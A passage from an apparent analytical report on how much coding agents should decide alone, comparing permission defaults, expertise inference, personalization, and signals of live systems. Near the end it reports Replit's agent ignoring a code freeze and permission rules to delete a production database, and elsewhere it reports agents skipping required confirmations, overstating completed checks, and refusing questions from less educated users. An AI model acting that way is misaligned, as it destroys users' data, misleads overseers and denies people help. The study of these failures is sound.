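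A separate setting controls how much the agent guesses. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a "Proactive" style in which Claude starts work at once and makes reasonable assumptions about routine decisions. Its instructions still tell Claude to check before deleting data or changing a shared or production system. Choosing the style doesn't change the permission mode, so an engineer can let the agent guess freely about the design and still require approval before it runs a script.

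The two settings overlap, however, because auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Recent versions of Claude Code use auto mode by default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, so users who have never changed a setting get an agent that both acts and guesses more freely.

The limits in auto mode depend on the action and on what the user has said. By default, the reviewing model blocks production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. A user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. To let Claude overwrite a branch of a project's shared history, for example, the user must say which branch. Users can also add limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude to wait for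 a review before deploying. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can lose such a limit when it compresses a long conversation, and recommends a written rule for users who need a hard guarantee.

None of these documented limits depends on how skilled the user seems. The engineer still has an advantage, because users need to know the right words to lift a block, and the shop owner may not know them.

nilenso found that the system prompt of Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, had separate instructions for attended and unattended runs. With a user present, the model had to confirm before taking any significant action beyond the clear scope of the request. Otherwise, it had to use its best judgment and avoid asking for more information. This is a sensible basis for the model's latitude, because the program can detect with certainty whether it is running unattended but can only estimate the user's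 skill.

Claude Code is stricter about actions in unattended runs, which now start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. It denies any action that needs approval and wasn't approved in advance. If the shop owner scheduled the clean-up for the middle of the night, Gemini CLI's instructions would have the model choose an interpretation and continue, while Claude Code would by default refuse the command that changed the accounts.

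Google's *Core concepts* likewise defines Gemini CLI's approval mode as the level of autonomy the user grants the agent. Users can save a cautious mode as their default, but they can turn on the mode that approves everything only from the command line, which makes it harder to leave on by accident. According to Google's *An important update transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026), Google restricted Gemini CLI to business licences and paid access keys in June 2026. Most individual users have since had to move to the replacement, Antigravity CLI, which lists its tool permission among its visible settings (Google, *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*).

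### Instructions the user doesn't see

An agent's system prompt, which few users read, partly determines how much freedom the agent has. The Claude Code prompt that nilenso examined in early 2026 included instructions not to add features or "improvements" beyond the request, such as tidying the code around a bug fix or adding extra options to a simple feature. Under its rules, three similar lines of code were better than "a premature abstraction", meaning a general-purpose tool built before anyone needs one. Cursor's terminal agent had instructions to state its assumptions and continue unless something blocked it. Each product's rules applied equally to novices and engineers, but an engineer who switched products would get different rules without being told.

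The current documentation shows how easily such a rule can disappear. Claude Code now has a full system prompt and a shorter one, and only the full one has the section on how to scope changes, write comments and check work. Writing a custom output style removes that section from the full prompt unless the user sets an option to keep it, so someone who wanted only a friendlier tone could lose the instructions on scope. Anthropic documents this, but a setting makes an agent predictable only if people can tell from its name what it changes.

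### Two defaults instead of one

Users could also choose between two ready-made sets of behaviour. *Two Silos* (2025), a post by Roo Code, which sells a coding agent, argues that vibe coders and "tinkerers" need different defaults and that a compromise frustrates both. For example, a product manager who wants to try out a landing page gives up after five minutes of configuration screens, while a senior engineer won't trust a tool until they know what it runs and when.

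Roo Code offers a single underlying agent with a default that works immediately and a second layer of controls that lets users adjust approvals, models and execution themselves. A vibe coder might approve everything automatically in a prototype session, while an engineer on a production system might require approval for each command. Roo Code admits that supporting both paths takes more testing and documentation, but bets that losing one of the two groups would be worse. It has a product to sell and offers no data to support this judgement.

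The proposal keeps the choice visible, as the uniform view requires, but both of its examples pair a type of user with a type of project. The shop owner with 3,000 customers would probably choose the path for vibe coders, because it needs no configuration, and would then approve everything automatically on a live system.

### What happened with earlier software

Programs that guess what their users mean are much older than coding agents. In the late 1960s, Warren Teitelman began building DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", for the programming system that became Interlisp. When a program stopped at a name the system didn't recognise, DWIM looked for a similar known name and tried that instead. In *The Evolution of Lisp* (1993), Guy Steele and Richard Gabriel record the complaint that Teitelman had tuned it only to his own typing errors.

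The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, describes a worse failure. Teitelman had added DWIM to the command system at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. A colleague typed a command to delete all backup files, whose names ended in a dollar sign. There weren't any, so DWIM interpreted the command as a request to delete every file and started doing so. The colleague stopped it after losing about half a dozen.

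The complaint about typing errors doesn't clearly favour uniform behaviour. DWIM made the same guesses for everyone, and they suited one person, so a version that learned each user's habits might have done better. The deletion is a clearer warning, because learning typing habits would not have made it safe to delete files on a guess. Interlisp let users set DWIM to "cautious" mode, in which it asked before making a correction, or "trusting" mode, in which it made most corrections without asking.

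In 1997 the magazine *Interactions* published *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*, a public debate between Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab about whether software should adapt to its users at all. Shneiderman wanted interfaces that people could understand, predict and control, so that they felt responsible for what they did. Maes replied that ordinary people had more to do on computers than they could manage by hand and would have to delegate some of it to programs adapted to their habits. But she also thought that users should understand these programs and be able to control them.

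Anyone who uses a coding agent has already accepted Maes's point about delegation, since they no longer direct each edit. Shneiderman's demand for predictability still applies, in that users should be able to predict which decisions the agent will make by itself.

In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Krzysztof Gajos, Katherine Everitt and colleagues measured how much predictability matters. They gave 23 people a toolbar with an extra area that offered copies of the buttons they were likely to need next. The right button was there either 50% or 70% of the time. The area showed either the most recently used buttons, which people can easily keep track of, or a random selection. Participants were more satisfied when the toolbar was more accurate and when it was more predictable. Higher accuracy also made them faster and led them to use the extra area more. Accuracy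 had a larger effect than predictability on speed, use of the extra area and some satisfaction ratings.

This counts against the strongest form of the uniform view, because people gained more from more accurate guesses than from predictable ones. The result partly reflects the size of the accuracy increase the researchers chose, and a smaller increase might have mattered less. Every toolbar button also stayed available in its usual position, so a bad prediction wasted only a glance. A coding agent's bad guess can do much more harm, and the user may need to know where to look to catch it.

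The cost model gives a rough idea of when that matters. Suppose an agent that adapts to the engineer guesses right 80% of the time instead of 70%. The engineer can no longer tell which decisions it will make alone, and so notices 85% of its errors instead of 90%. In production the two changes nearly cancel out, with an expected loss of about 60 minutes either way. In a prototype the adaptive agent is better. It is also better for the novice in production if their chance of noticing an error falls from 30% to 25%, because unpredictability makes less difference to someone who already misses most errors. On these invented numbers, the argument from predictability is strongest for experienced people working on live systems.

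### The same decisions with different explanations

A middle position lets the agent adapt how it talks to each user but not what it may decide. In the clean-up, it would take "inactive" to mean a year without a login and stop at the same point for both users. It could ask the engineer, "Deactivate or hard-delete?" and the owner, "Should these customers be able to come back and find their old bookings?"

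Two of Claude Code's output styles work roughly like this, though the user chooses them. In the "Explanatory" style, Claude does the task as usual and adds short notes explaining its choices. In the "Concise" style, it does equally thorough work but says less about it. In the "Learning" style, Claude goes beyond explanation and leaves some of the code for the user to write.

If the agent tailors only its wording, a wrong estimate of the user does little damage. An engineer mistaken for a novice reads a few unnecessary sentences, while a real novice could benefit greatly. If plainer wording raised the chance that the owner's answer settled the matter from 0.4 to 0.8, the expected loss from asking in production would fall from 254 minutes to about 86, without any change in what the agent may do. Whether tailoring helps in practice has to be tested in trials of personalized agents.

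Wording and decisions are harder to separate than this suggests. If the agent simplifies the owner's question to "hide them or delete them?", it has ruled out archiving and deactivating without saying so. A shorter report can have a similar effect, even when the work is the same. If the agent tells the engineer only that it has deactivated 400 accounts, the engineer doesn't learn that it took "inactive" to mean a year without a login. Anthropic guards against the most dangerous omissions by keeping security warnings and confirmations for destructive actions at full length in the Concise style. An agent that adapts its explanations would also need to keep stating its assumptions in full.

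Better answers also make more questions worth asking. If the chance of a useful answer is 0.8, asking the owner is better than guessing under the cost model even in the prototype, where guessing was previously better. An agent that improved its wording but changed nothing else would miss some of the benefit.

### Who changes the defaults?

The main objection is that people who can't program are the least likely to change a setting or know which one to choose. The usability researcher Jared Spool describes an informal survey in *Do Users Change Their Settings?* (2011). In the early days of personal computers, Spool's team asked several hundred people for their Microsoft Word settings files. Fewer than 5% had changed anything, although programmers and designers changed a great deal. Word's automatic saving was off by default only because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros,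 but users assumed that Microsoft had a good reason for it.

Claude Code's users appear more willing to change their settings. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% had used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. But these figures don't separate novices from engineers, and someone who clicks "don't ask again" to get rid of a prompt has hardly made a considered choice about how much the agent should decide.

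So for many novices, whoever sets the default decides how much the agent will infer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the earlier default "purposefully conservative". When auto mode replaced it, people who had chosen their own default either kept it or were asked whether they wanted to switch. A shop owner who had never opened the settings got only a notice of the change.

The company has to choose some default, and in the cost model the better choice depends on the mix of requests and the length of each interruption. Compared with the better option in each case, always asking takes the two prototype users about one extra minute in total, whereas always guessing takes the two production users about 222 extra minutes. With equal numbers of novices and engineers, asking is the better default unless prototype requests outnumber production requests by roughly 200 to one.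 If each interruption takes 25 minutes, guessing becomes better at a ratio of about four to one.

Defenders of uniform behaviour can reply that the product should ask once and then show the answer. Google's Antigravity IDE, a code editor with a built-in agent, does something like this. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* describes a setup process that asks how the user wants to use the agent and displays the policies for running commands and reviewing work. It tells readers to choose "Review-driven development for now", and Flutter's *Google Antigravity*, a page for app developers, recommends the same option.

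This helps only if the user understands the question. A "terminal execution policy" means nothing to the shop owner, who will accept whichever setting is recommended. The owner could easily answer "Will real customers use this app?" or "Will anyone read the code before it goes live?" The product could then choose the settings from the answers and display them in the same plain terms.

An answer given once at installation also goes out of date. The owner may have truthfully said that the app had no customers, and a year later it has 3,000. An engineer who gave the agent a lot of freedom on games may want to give it much less on payments. Attaching the setting to the project solves part of this problem. Claude Code lets a project make plan mode the default for its terminal sessions, so the live booking app could start cautiously for whoever opened it. It also ignores a project's own settings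 file if that file would switch on auto or bypass mode, so a downloaded project can't give the agent more freedom that way.

Somebody still has to change the setting when the app goes live, and the owner may not think of it. The agent could notice the first real bookings and suggest a more cautious mode. It would then be estimating the stakes, but the owner would see the estimate and could reject it. The owner would also understand what they had agreed to more easily if the status bar read "I can change customer records without asking you" instead of "Auto mode on".

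## Can an agent judge a user's expertise, and does tailoring to the person help?

An agent that follows a project setting doesn't have to judge the user, but one that bases its latitude on the user's need or competence must do so early. Anthropic's model rated users' expertise after reading whole sessions, whereas an agent deciding what "clean up the inactive users" means may have only those five words. The judgement also has to be specific to the task.

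### Guessing expertise from a message

*Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) tested how well language models place users on a five-level scale from novice to expert. Judging from the opening question alone, two models were right 16% to 22% of the time, about the same as random guessing. One of them, GPT-4o, also changed its answers between runs on the same question.

These accuracy figures were more or less inevitable. The questions came from exams, and the researchers assigned each simulated user's level separately, so the wording revealed little about who was asking. Coding agents can face the same problem. A shop owner who pastes in an error message, or a request that an engineer friend wrote, will look like an engineer.

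People's own wording is more informative. Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, collected 1,270 queries that 40 students typed to a chatbot about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise on each query. After seeing ten rated queries from the same student, GPT-4.1 estimated the student's expertise on new ones from the text with an average error of 0.49 levels. Adding the timing of the student's keystrokes cut the error to 0.40. Four methods from earlier research had errors of 1.16 to 1.35 levels. Always guessing "novice" would have had a lower error than all four, at 0.95, because the students rated themselves novices on about half of the queries.

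The error rates were low only when the model had examples from the same person. The estimates got worse when the examples came from other students, as they would have to for a new user. Even with good examples, the model could misjudge a student from the text. When one student with expert knowledge asked to be told everything about two scheduling methods, the model took this for a novice's question. A vague request to a coding agent is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from an expert in a hurry or from someone who doesn't know the options. The students' ratings of themselves also rose and fell within a session, as they learned more or came across something unfamiliar.

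Humans find these judgements hard too. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to rate users' expertise in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, about a quarter of them on programming. To check the ratings, three of the researchers labelled some conversations themselves. They found it so hard to distinguish five levels of expertise that they used three instead, and with three levels they agreed with the model at least 70% of the time. An agent might therefore be able to sort users roughly into beginners, intermediates and experts after a few messages, but not precisely enough to justify five grades of latitude.

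Some of the cues designers use to judge expertise have little to do with skill. *Towards Conversational Development Environments* (2025) describes a system for refining software requirements, with an "expertise estimator" that prompts a model to look for expressions of goodwill, metaphors, fluency, organised information and references to past expertise. A polite, fluent shop owner would score higher on these cues than a blunt engineer writing in a second language. Newer models can still misjudge people from their writing. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that frontier models made severe errors when judging the age of a text's author. It covers only three texts on one topic, so it doesn't establish how often such errors happen.

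### Worse help for people who seem less educated

An agent that decides someone is a novice may also do worse work for them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions, each with a short biography of the user. When the biography described someone with little education, all three models gave fewer correct answers on a test of common misconceptions. One of them, Claude 3 Opus, refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% without a biography. In some refusals it told users that the question seemed too technical for someone of their background, although it answered the same question correctly for others.

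These models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures. Still, the result is a problem for any policy that depends on labelling users. Under both latitude by need and latitude by competence, the agent is supposed to work equally well for everyone and change only how much it decides alone. Neither would justify writing weaker access rules for a shop owner because their spelling is poor.

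Cues that suggest a user's skill can also suggest their identity. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing changed models' answers about medicine, law and pay. The models recommended lower salaries for job applicants who weren't White, for example. Stating an identity can have a different effect from signalling it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two small open models and found more refusals when the prompt stated that the user was Black, but almost none when the instructions were in African American dialect. Neither study involved coding, but an agent that looks for signs of skill in a message is looking at many of the same features of language.

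### Which mistake costs more

The cost model can compare the two ways of misjudging a user. Suppose that the agent asks anyone it takes for a novice a question in plain language, and that a real novice's answer then settles the matter 80% of the time. Anyone it takes for an engineer gets a short technical question in production and a guess in a prototype. A real engineer needs an extra minute to read the plain version. With the model's other numbers unchanged, these are the extra costs compared with judging the user correctly:

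| Mistake | Prototype | Production |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes a novice for an engineer | 1.7 minutes | 168 minutes |
| The agent takes an engineer for a novice | 1.9 minutes | 1 minute |

In a prototype, the two mistakes are about equally bad, and neither matters much. In production, the agent should use the technical version only if it is more than 99.4% sure that the user is an engineer. None of the methods above can make it nearly that sure, so it should ask everyone in plain language, which doesn't require judging expertise.

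This conclusion depends on the novice's version barely inconveniencing an engineer. If its previews and confirmations took an engineer 20 extra minutes, the agent could use the technical version when it was about 89% sure the user was an engineer, and a good estimate of expertise would be worth having. The harm from a wrong estimate also depends on how the agent uses it. An agent that follows latitude by need might guess for supposed novices instead of asking them. An engineer it mistook for a novice would then lose about 56 minutes in production because the agent never asked a question they could easily have answered. Mistaking a novice for an engineer would still be serious, since the agent might leave out the rule that stops customers from reading each other's bookings.

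Overestimating a user's expertise, the more harmful mistake, may also be the more common one. Palta and colleagues compared the expertise in users' own messages with the level that Copilot's replies seemed to assume. The replies assumed too much expertise in 57.4% of conversations and too little in 4.23%. The conversations took place in June 2024 with a general chatbot, so the rates for current coding agents could be quite different.

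Users mostly seemed content with replies pitched above their level. Their satisfaction, as estimated by a model, was lower when replies were pitched below their level, especially on complex tasks. But underestimation explained only about 3% of the variation, and the study can't show causation. Even perfect satisfaction data would be a poor guide, because a novice can be pleased with work they can't evaluate. Fawzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which novices were more likely to accept AI-written code without understanding it. An engineer will complain if the agent explains what a database is, while a shop owner may say nothing about a question they didn't follow. A company that tuned its agent on complaints would therefore make it overestimate users.

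### Asking users about themselves

The agent could ask users how much they know. Cao and Huang built a system that does this, with questions about what the user knows and how they reason. After an average of 1.2 questions, it identified the right level 77% to 87% of the time with simulated users and 56% to 77% of the time with people. The researchers had assigned each person a level to act out and a list of concepts they were supposed to know, so it is hard to say how well the system would do with real novices. Questions that were too difficult also tended to frustrate users, which is a problem because the system has to start asking before it knows what a user will find difficult.

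Tailoring answers to the level a user states works about as well as tailoring them to the level a model infers. Park and colleagues invited 16 of their students back to rate three answers to each of their earlier queries on a five-point scale. Untailored answers averaged 3.59. Answers tailored to the student's reported level averaged 4.01, and those tailored to the inferred level averaged 3.98. The difference between the two tailored scores could easily be chance. People therefore seem to like tailored explanations, and an agent can provide them without monitoring users' typing.

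However, asking "How well do you know databases?" interrupts the shop owner for as long as asking "Should these customers be able to come back and find their old bookings?" The agent learns what to do with the accounts only from the second answer, which may also reveal how much the owner understands. Asking about expertise makes more sense once per project, when the answer can guide many later decisions. Even then, people who have never heard of access rules can't easily tell how much they don't know.

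### Written guidance from a developer's past sessions

An agent can also tailor its work to a developer's habits without estimating their expertise. *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (Huang, Du and Lan, 2026) tests whether an agent does better work when it has notes on how a particular developer likes to work. The notes are a "skill", a file of instructions that the agent reads before starting. A developer who often objects to sweeping rewrites might get a skill with an instruction to keep changes small.

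The researchers used SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions behind several of the findings above. Only 206 sessions from 13 developers were complete enough to run again. About 80% of each developer's sessions went into writing that developer's skill, and the rest, 42 sessions in total, were kept for testing. A program drafted each skill from patterns in the developer's messages, and a language model then revised it, keeping only rules supported by at least two sessions.

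In each test, the agent received the developer's original first message and a copy of the project as it was at the time. A language model played the developer. It had a summary of everything the real developer had asked for, and it followed up on whatever the agent missed. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored the work out of 100. The researchers repeated the procedure with five random divisions of the sessions, for 210 test runs under each condition.

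They first compared personalized skills with no skill in eight set-ups, pairing each of two models that wrote the skills with four configurations of the coding agent. The personalized skills raised the average score in six of the eight, but the difference was statistically significant in only one, where the score rose from 70.22 to 72.04 (p = .031). Even if personalization did nothing, eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result.

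They then used one of these set-ups to compare the skill written for the developer with one written for another developer chosen at random and with a generic one drawn from everyone's sessions.

| Guidance for the agent | Average score | Gain over no skill | Runs in which the simulated developer had to follow up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.27 | – | 24.8% |
| The developer's own skill | 67.64 | 2.37 | 31.0% |
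| Another developer's skill | 67.75 | 2.48 | 27.6% |
| Generic skill | 68.38 | 3.11 | 30.0% |

The generic skill's gain was statistically significant (p = .003), while the gain from the developer's own skill was not (p = .084). The generic skill helped 11 of the 13 developers, and the personal one helped six. The direct comparison between the two was inconclusive (p = .392), so these results don't show that generic guidance is better than personal guidance. The stronger evidence against personalization is that another developer's skill worked just as well as the developer's own. Leaving a developer's own sessions out of the generic skill also made almost no difference, with scores of 68.37 and 68.38.

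Two computer science students checked a sample of the skills' rules against the developers' messages and found at least weak support for about 87% of them. The skills may have helped mainly by making the agent more thorough. With the developer's own skill, the share of runs reporting a successful check of the work rose from 43% to 59%, and the other two skills had similar effects. Nearly every developer benefits from an agent that tests its work, so the agent has little need to identify which developer it is working for.

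Personal guidance did better when the developer had done similar work before. In one of the five divisions, 12 test tasks had at least six related sessions in the developer's history. On these tasks the personal skill scored 10.17 points higher than no skill and 5.67 points higher than the generic one. With fewer related sessions, the generic skill did better. Twelve tasks are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern makes sense. The agent has good evidence about how to make a database change if the engineer has already corrected six similar ones, but it has no such history to use with a shop owner who is new to it.

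This study shows that a fairly accurate profile of a person need not lead to better work for that person. It doesn't test whether novices and engineers need different latitude, because the skills recorded habits, such as how a developer communicates and handles follow-ups, rather than how much the developer knew.

### A second agent that keeps track of the user

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToM-SWE*, report much larger gains from a more elaborate system. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else wants and believes. One agent does the coding, and a second keeps a model of the user, which consists of full past sessions, a summary of the user's aims and preferences in each, and an overall profile. When the coding agent is unsure what the user means, it can consult the second agent, which searches these records and suggests what the user probably wants.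 The second agent updates the profile after each session.

The researchers built a benchmark in which the agent gets a vague version of a real bug report and can look up 20 earlier sessions with the same simulated user. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model, the two-agent system solved 59.7% of the problems, while an ordinary agent solved 18.1%. Simulated users also rated the two-agent system higher (3.62 out of 5, versus 2.57). Letting an ordinary agent search the old sessions helped much less, and with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reduced the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%.

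Part of the advantage probably has little to do with knowing the user. On another set of vague bug reports, with no past sessions available, the two-agent system still solved 63.4% of the problems, compared with 51.9% for the ordinary agent. Using a second model to work out what a request means can evidently help even without any history of the user.

The benchmark's users are also easier to learn about than real ones. Zhou and colleagues derived 15 profiles from real developers' sessions, then had GPT-5 rewrite the old messages to match each profile, so a developer who was supposed to be brief was brief throughout. Some simulated users would answer only one question, or refused to answer if the agent asked too many at once. The tests checked only whether the bug was fixed, so the profile may have helped largely by showing the agent how to get answers from each user. Huang, Du and Lan used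 developers' messages unedited, which may be one reason they found so little benefit.

Zhou and colleagues also tried their system with 17 professional developers, who used it for their own work for three weeks. In 209 sessions, the second agent made 174 suggestions about what the developer wanted. The developers accepted 74.1% of them unchanged and another 12.1% after changing them. The study had no comparison group, so the acceptance rate can't show whether the work improved or whether generic advice would have done as well. Two of the quoted suggestions, to add tests for a new function and to keep edits minimal, would suit many engineers.

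The suggestions worked best when a request was moderately vague and gave some technical context. Success dropped significantly for very vague requests, so the suggestions may help the shop owner less. But the developers saw each suggestion and could correct or reject it before the agent went ahead. The owner could do the same if the agent said, "Last time you wanted to keep old bookings, so I'll hide these accounts and delete nothing."

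### Meeting needs that users state

An agent can also serve different people by waiting for them to explain what they need and then doing it. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this by pairing programming tasks with simulated users, such as a student who needs explanations, an analyst who isn't allowed to create database indexes, a shop owner who can't install software, and a senior engineer who doesn't want introductory tutorials.

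The researchers turn the preferences and constraints in each user's profile into requirements that a program or a model can check. They avoid deriving requirements from a job title or demographic group alone. For the shop owner, the requirements might include a preview and a way to restore the previous version. The researchers decide in advance when the simulated user will mention each requirement and what evidence will show that the agent has met it. If the agent falls short, the simulated user says what is missing and the agent can try again.

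The full collection has 231 pairs of tasks and users. The public release has 100 of these pairs, which together have 186 added requirements. An agent gets a "joint pass" only if it completes the original task and meets all of the user's requirements. GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort had the highest joint pass rate, 48%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 42% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 40%. These rates don't measure how often agents fail real users, because the researchers looked for tasks that a reference model, GPT-6 Luna, could complete for an ordinary user but not for the one in the pair.

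PersonaCodeBench tests whether agents can meet needs that the user eventually states, and it gives no credit for guessing them from a profile. One experiment suggests that knowing them earlier wouldn't have helped much. GPT-6 Luna achieved a joint pass on 19% of the pairs when the user revealed the requirements gradually, and on 20% when it had all of them from the start. Without the added requirements and the process around them, it passed 45%. The selection of tasks exaggerates the gap between 20% and 45%, since it favoured pairs on which this same model struggled, so the small difference between 19% and 20% is more informative. Even if the agent had guessed perfectly what these users wanted, it would still have failed on most pairs.

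In the runs that could be graded, GPT-6 Luna met the requirements of four of five senior reviewers but only one of four shop owners and four of 15 managers. The groups are small and had different tasks, so the comparison is rough. In one shop owner's task, the agent supplied a preview and a script for undoing its changes, but testing the script removed the changes and the agent didn't reapply them. In another, it practised restoring a backup on the wrong file and didn't stop for the confirmation that the owner required. In a manager's task, the agent reported that its checks had passed but didn't list what a user should do and see in each case. People who can't read code may need more from an agent than a working patch, and an agent can have this information about them and still fail to meet those needs.

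### Profiles that users can see and correct

An agent that tailors its work across sessions has to store information about the user. Huang and colleagues note that coding sessions can contain passwords, confidential business details and signs of how a person communicates, and that a skill gathers such information into a lasting profile. They recommend that developers be able to inspect and correct the profile, that explicit requests override it, and that nobody use it for employee surveillance or performance reviews. For example, a manager might want to see a profile recording that an engineer keeps needing help with databases. Zhou and colleagues recommend explicit consent, minimal storage and deletion under the user's control, and suggest keeping the profile on the user's device.

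Hidden inferences are harder to correct than written notes. According to *DAIQ* (2025), language models infer demographic attributes from neutral questions, and systems that record these guesses can create profiles that users cannot inspect, correct or opt out of. Park and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can affect the same typing measurements as a lack of knowledge. An engineer with a hand injury could therefore get simpler answers for weeks without learning why.

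An agent can record what people do with it instead of rating how much they know. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in from a developer's approvals, refusals and corrections. It keeps separate estimates for each project. If a developer refuses several changes to one sensitive file, the agent asks more often about similar changes, and after repeated approvals elsewhere it asks less often. The developer can look up the preferences it has learned and revoke one without losing the rest. Rules such as "never write to this folder" stay fixed whatever the agent learns.

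The evaluation used only 11 file changes and invented histories for two developers, one cautious and one permissive. For the cautious developer, Hedwig checked in on all four changes that called for it and made two unnecessary check-ins. For the permissive developer, it checked in four times when no check-ins were needed.

Learning from approvals could badly mislead an agent working for the shop owner. In the evaluation, Hedwig inferred from a history with at least 90% approvals that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve at least 93% of permission prompts, so a typical user would exceed 90% whether or not they read what they approved. An owner who clicks "yes" to everything would teach the agent to treat them like an expert and stop asking.

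The owner could correct this only if they could read and understand the profile. Someone who never uses the terminal can't, in practice, inspect a list of preferences behind a terminal command, though an engineer can. A label such as "Novice, low risk tolerance" would help little more, because the owner can't tell what the agent will do with it. A note such as "You want to see the names of affected customers before I change their records" describes the agent's behaviour and makes no claim about the owner's ability. If it is wrong, or becomes wrong when the owner hires someone to look after the database, anyone can see what to change.

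## Can an agent tell what is at stake and what can be undone?

A coding agent can investigate the stakes of a request more easily than the expertise of the person making it. For example, it can often find out which database the app uses by opening a file, but it can't find out how much the shop owner knows about databases that way. The agent still has to be careful, because many of the signals it can read are labels that somebody chose, and they may be wrong.

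### Signals of a live system

| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Branch name | Changes to "main" reach customers, and changes to "experiment" don't | The branch determines the version of the code, not which database the code connects to |
| Environment name, such as "staging" | This is a practice copy of the system | Staging may share a key, a disk or a database with the live system |
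| Credentials | A key made for a small job can't do much harm | The key may have permission to do everything |
| Deployment settings | They list what is running and where | The file may be out of date or on another computer |
| Live traffic | Visitors rely on the app | A booking page may have no visitors at 3 a.m., and the agent may not have access to the figures |
| Customer data | Real names and recent bookings belong to real customers | Invented customers can look real, and a faulty query can make a full database look empty |

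Northflank, a company that hosts software, argues that "the boundary matters more than the label". If the staging system's key can write to the production system, the two aren't really separate. The agent should therefore trace what a command can reach, which takes some investigation. For example, Replit, a platform for building apps with AI, warns in its documentation that an app may use a database address the user once added by hand instead of the built-in one.

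When the signals conflict, the cost model gives strong reason to treat the system as live. For the engineer, an unneeded question about a prototype wastes about a minute, while guessing on a live system takes about 55 minutes more of their time than asking. The agent should therefore skip the question only if it is more than about 98% sure that the system isn't live. For the shop owner, who notices fewer errors, it would have to be more than 99.9% sure. An agent that recognises a live system also has to act more cautiously, but the agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly did so when the request mentioned a production system.

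### The same clean-up on a laptop and on a live database

Suppose the owner has confirmed that "clean up the inactive users" means blocking everyone who hasn't logged in for a year. The owner's laptop holds last week's copy of the customer database.

The agent first reads the app's settings and checks that the database address belongs to the laptop. The customers in the copy have real names, so the data alone wouldn't distinguish it from the live database. The agent then looks for anything that could have effects outside the laptop. The app emails customers when it blocks their accounts, and the copy came with the live key for the email service, so the agent switches email off to keep the practice run from sending 400 real messages. The script blocks 400 accounts, and the agent finds that 31 of them have upcoming bookings. It corrects the mistake in a few minutes by changing the script to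 skip those customers, reloading the copy and trying again.

On the live database, the agent first recounts the accounts, because some customers have logged in or booked since last week. It makes a backup, records which accounts it will change, and shows the owner the list. Once the owner approves, it runs the script inside a transaction, a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. If the script blocks 3,000 accounts instead of 369, the agent can cancel the transaction before any customer notices.

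After the transaction takes effect, the agent needs a second script to unblock the accounts it recorded, because restoring the whole backup would also erase newer bookings.

A laptop isn't automatically safe either. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* is about links that make one folder lead to another. Because of these links, a command that seems to delete files in one folder can delete files elsewhere.

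### What version control restores

Version control, usually a program called Git, stores successive versions of a project's files. It can restore any file the agent changed if someone had committed an earlier version, but uncommitted work may be lost permanently. Git also can't undo changes to the app's database, its cloud servers or the outside services it uses.

| What the agent did | What can reverse it | What may remain |
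|---|---|---|
| Deleted database rows | A backup | The backup lacks whatever customers did after it |
| Removed a column from a table (a schema migration) | A second migration can add the column again | The column comes back empty unless a backup has its contents |
| Emailed customers | Nothing, though a second email can correct the first | Customers have read the first email |
| Charged a card twice | A refund | The customer may have paid an overdraft fee |
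| Published a password | Replacing the password | Anyone who used it may have copied the data, and Git keeps the old password in its history |
| Deleted a cloud server or disk | The hosting company, if it keeps deleted resources for a while | The app was down in the meantime |

Whether a deletion can be undone can depend on how it was requested. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread from April 2026, an employee of the hosting company Railway explained that users could recover a deleted disk for 48 hours if they had deleted it through the website. If a program had sent the same instruction directly to Railway, the deletion was immediate and permanent. Agents often send instructions directly.

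Backups also differ in what they can restore. According to Railway's documentation, an ordinary backup restores a disk only to the time of the last snapshot, and restoring it removes any newer backups. Point-in-time recovery can return a database to any moment in its archive, but only if the user has already enabled it. An agent that finds the word "backup" in the settings therefore still doesn't know whether it can restore the data to the moment before a mistake.

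### Four agents that destroyed live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin lost a database while building an app with Replit's agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He says on SaaStr's website that he has built more than ten production applications "without writing a line of traditional code", though Fortune (2025) described him as a software engineer.

heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin's standing instructions required the agent to get explicit permission for every change, and that he had also declared a freeze. When the agent saw what it took to be an empty database, it nevertheless ran a command to update the database's structure. By SaaStr's count, this deleted the records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

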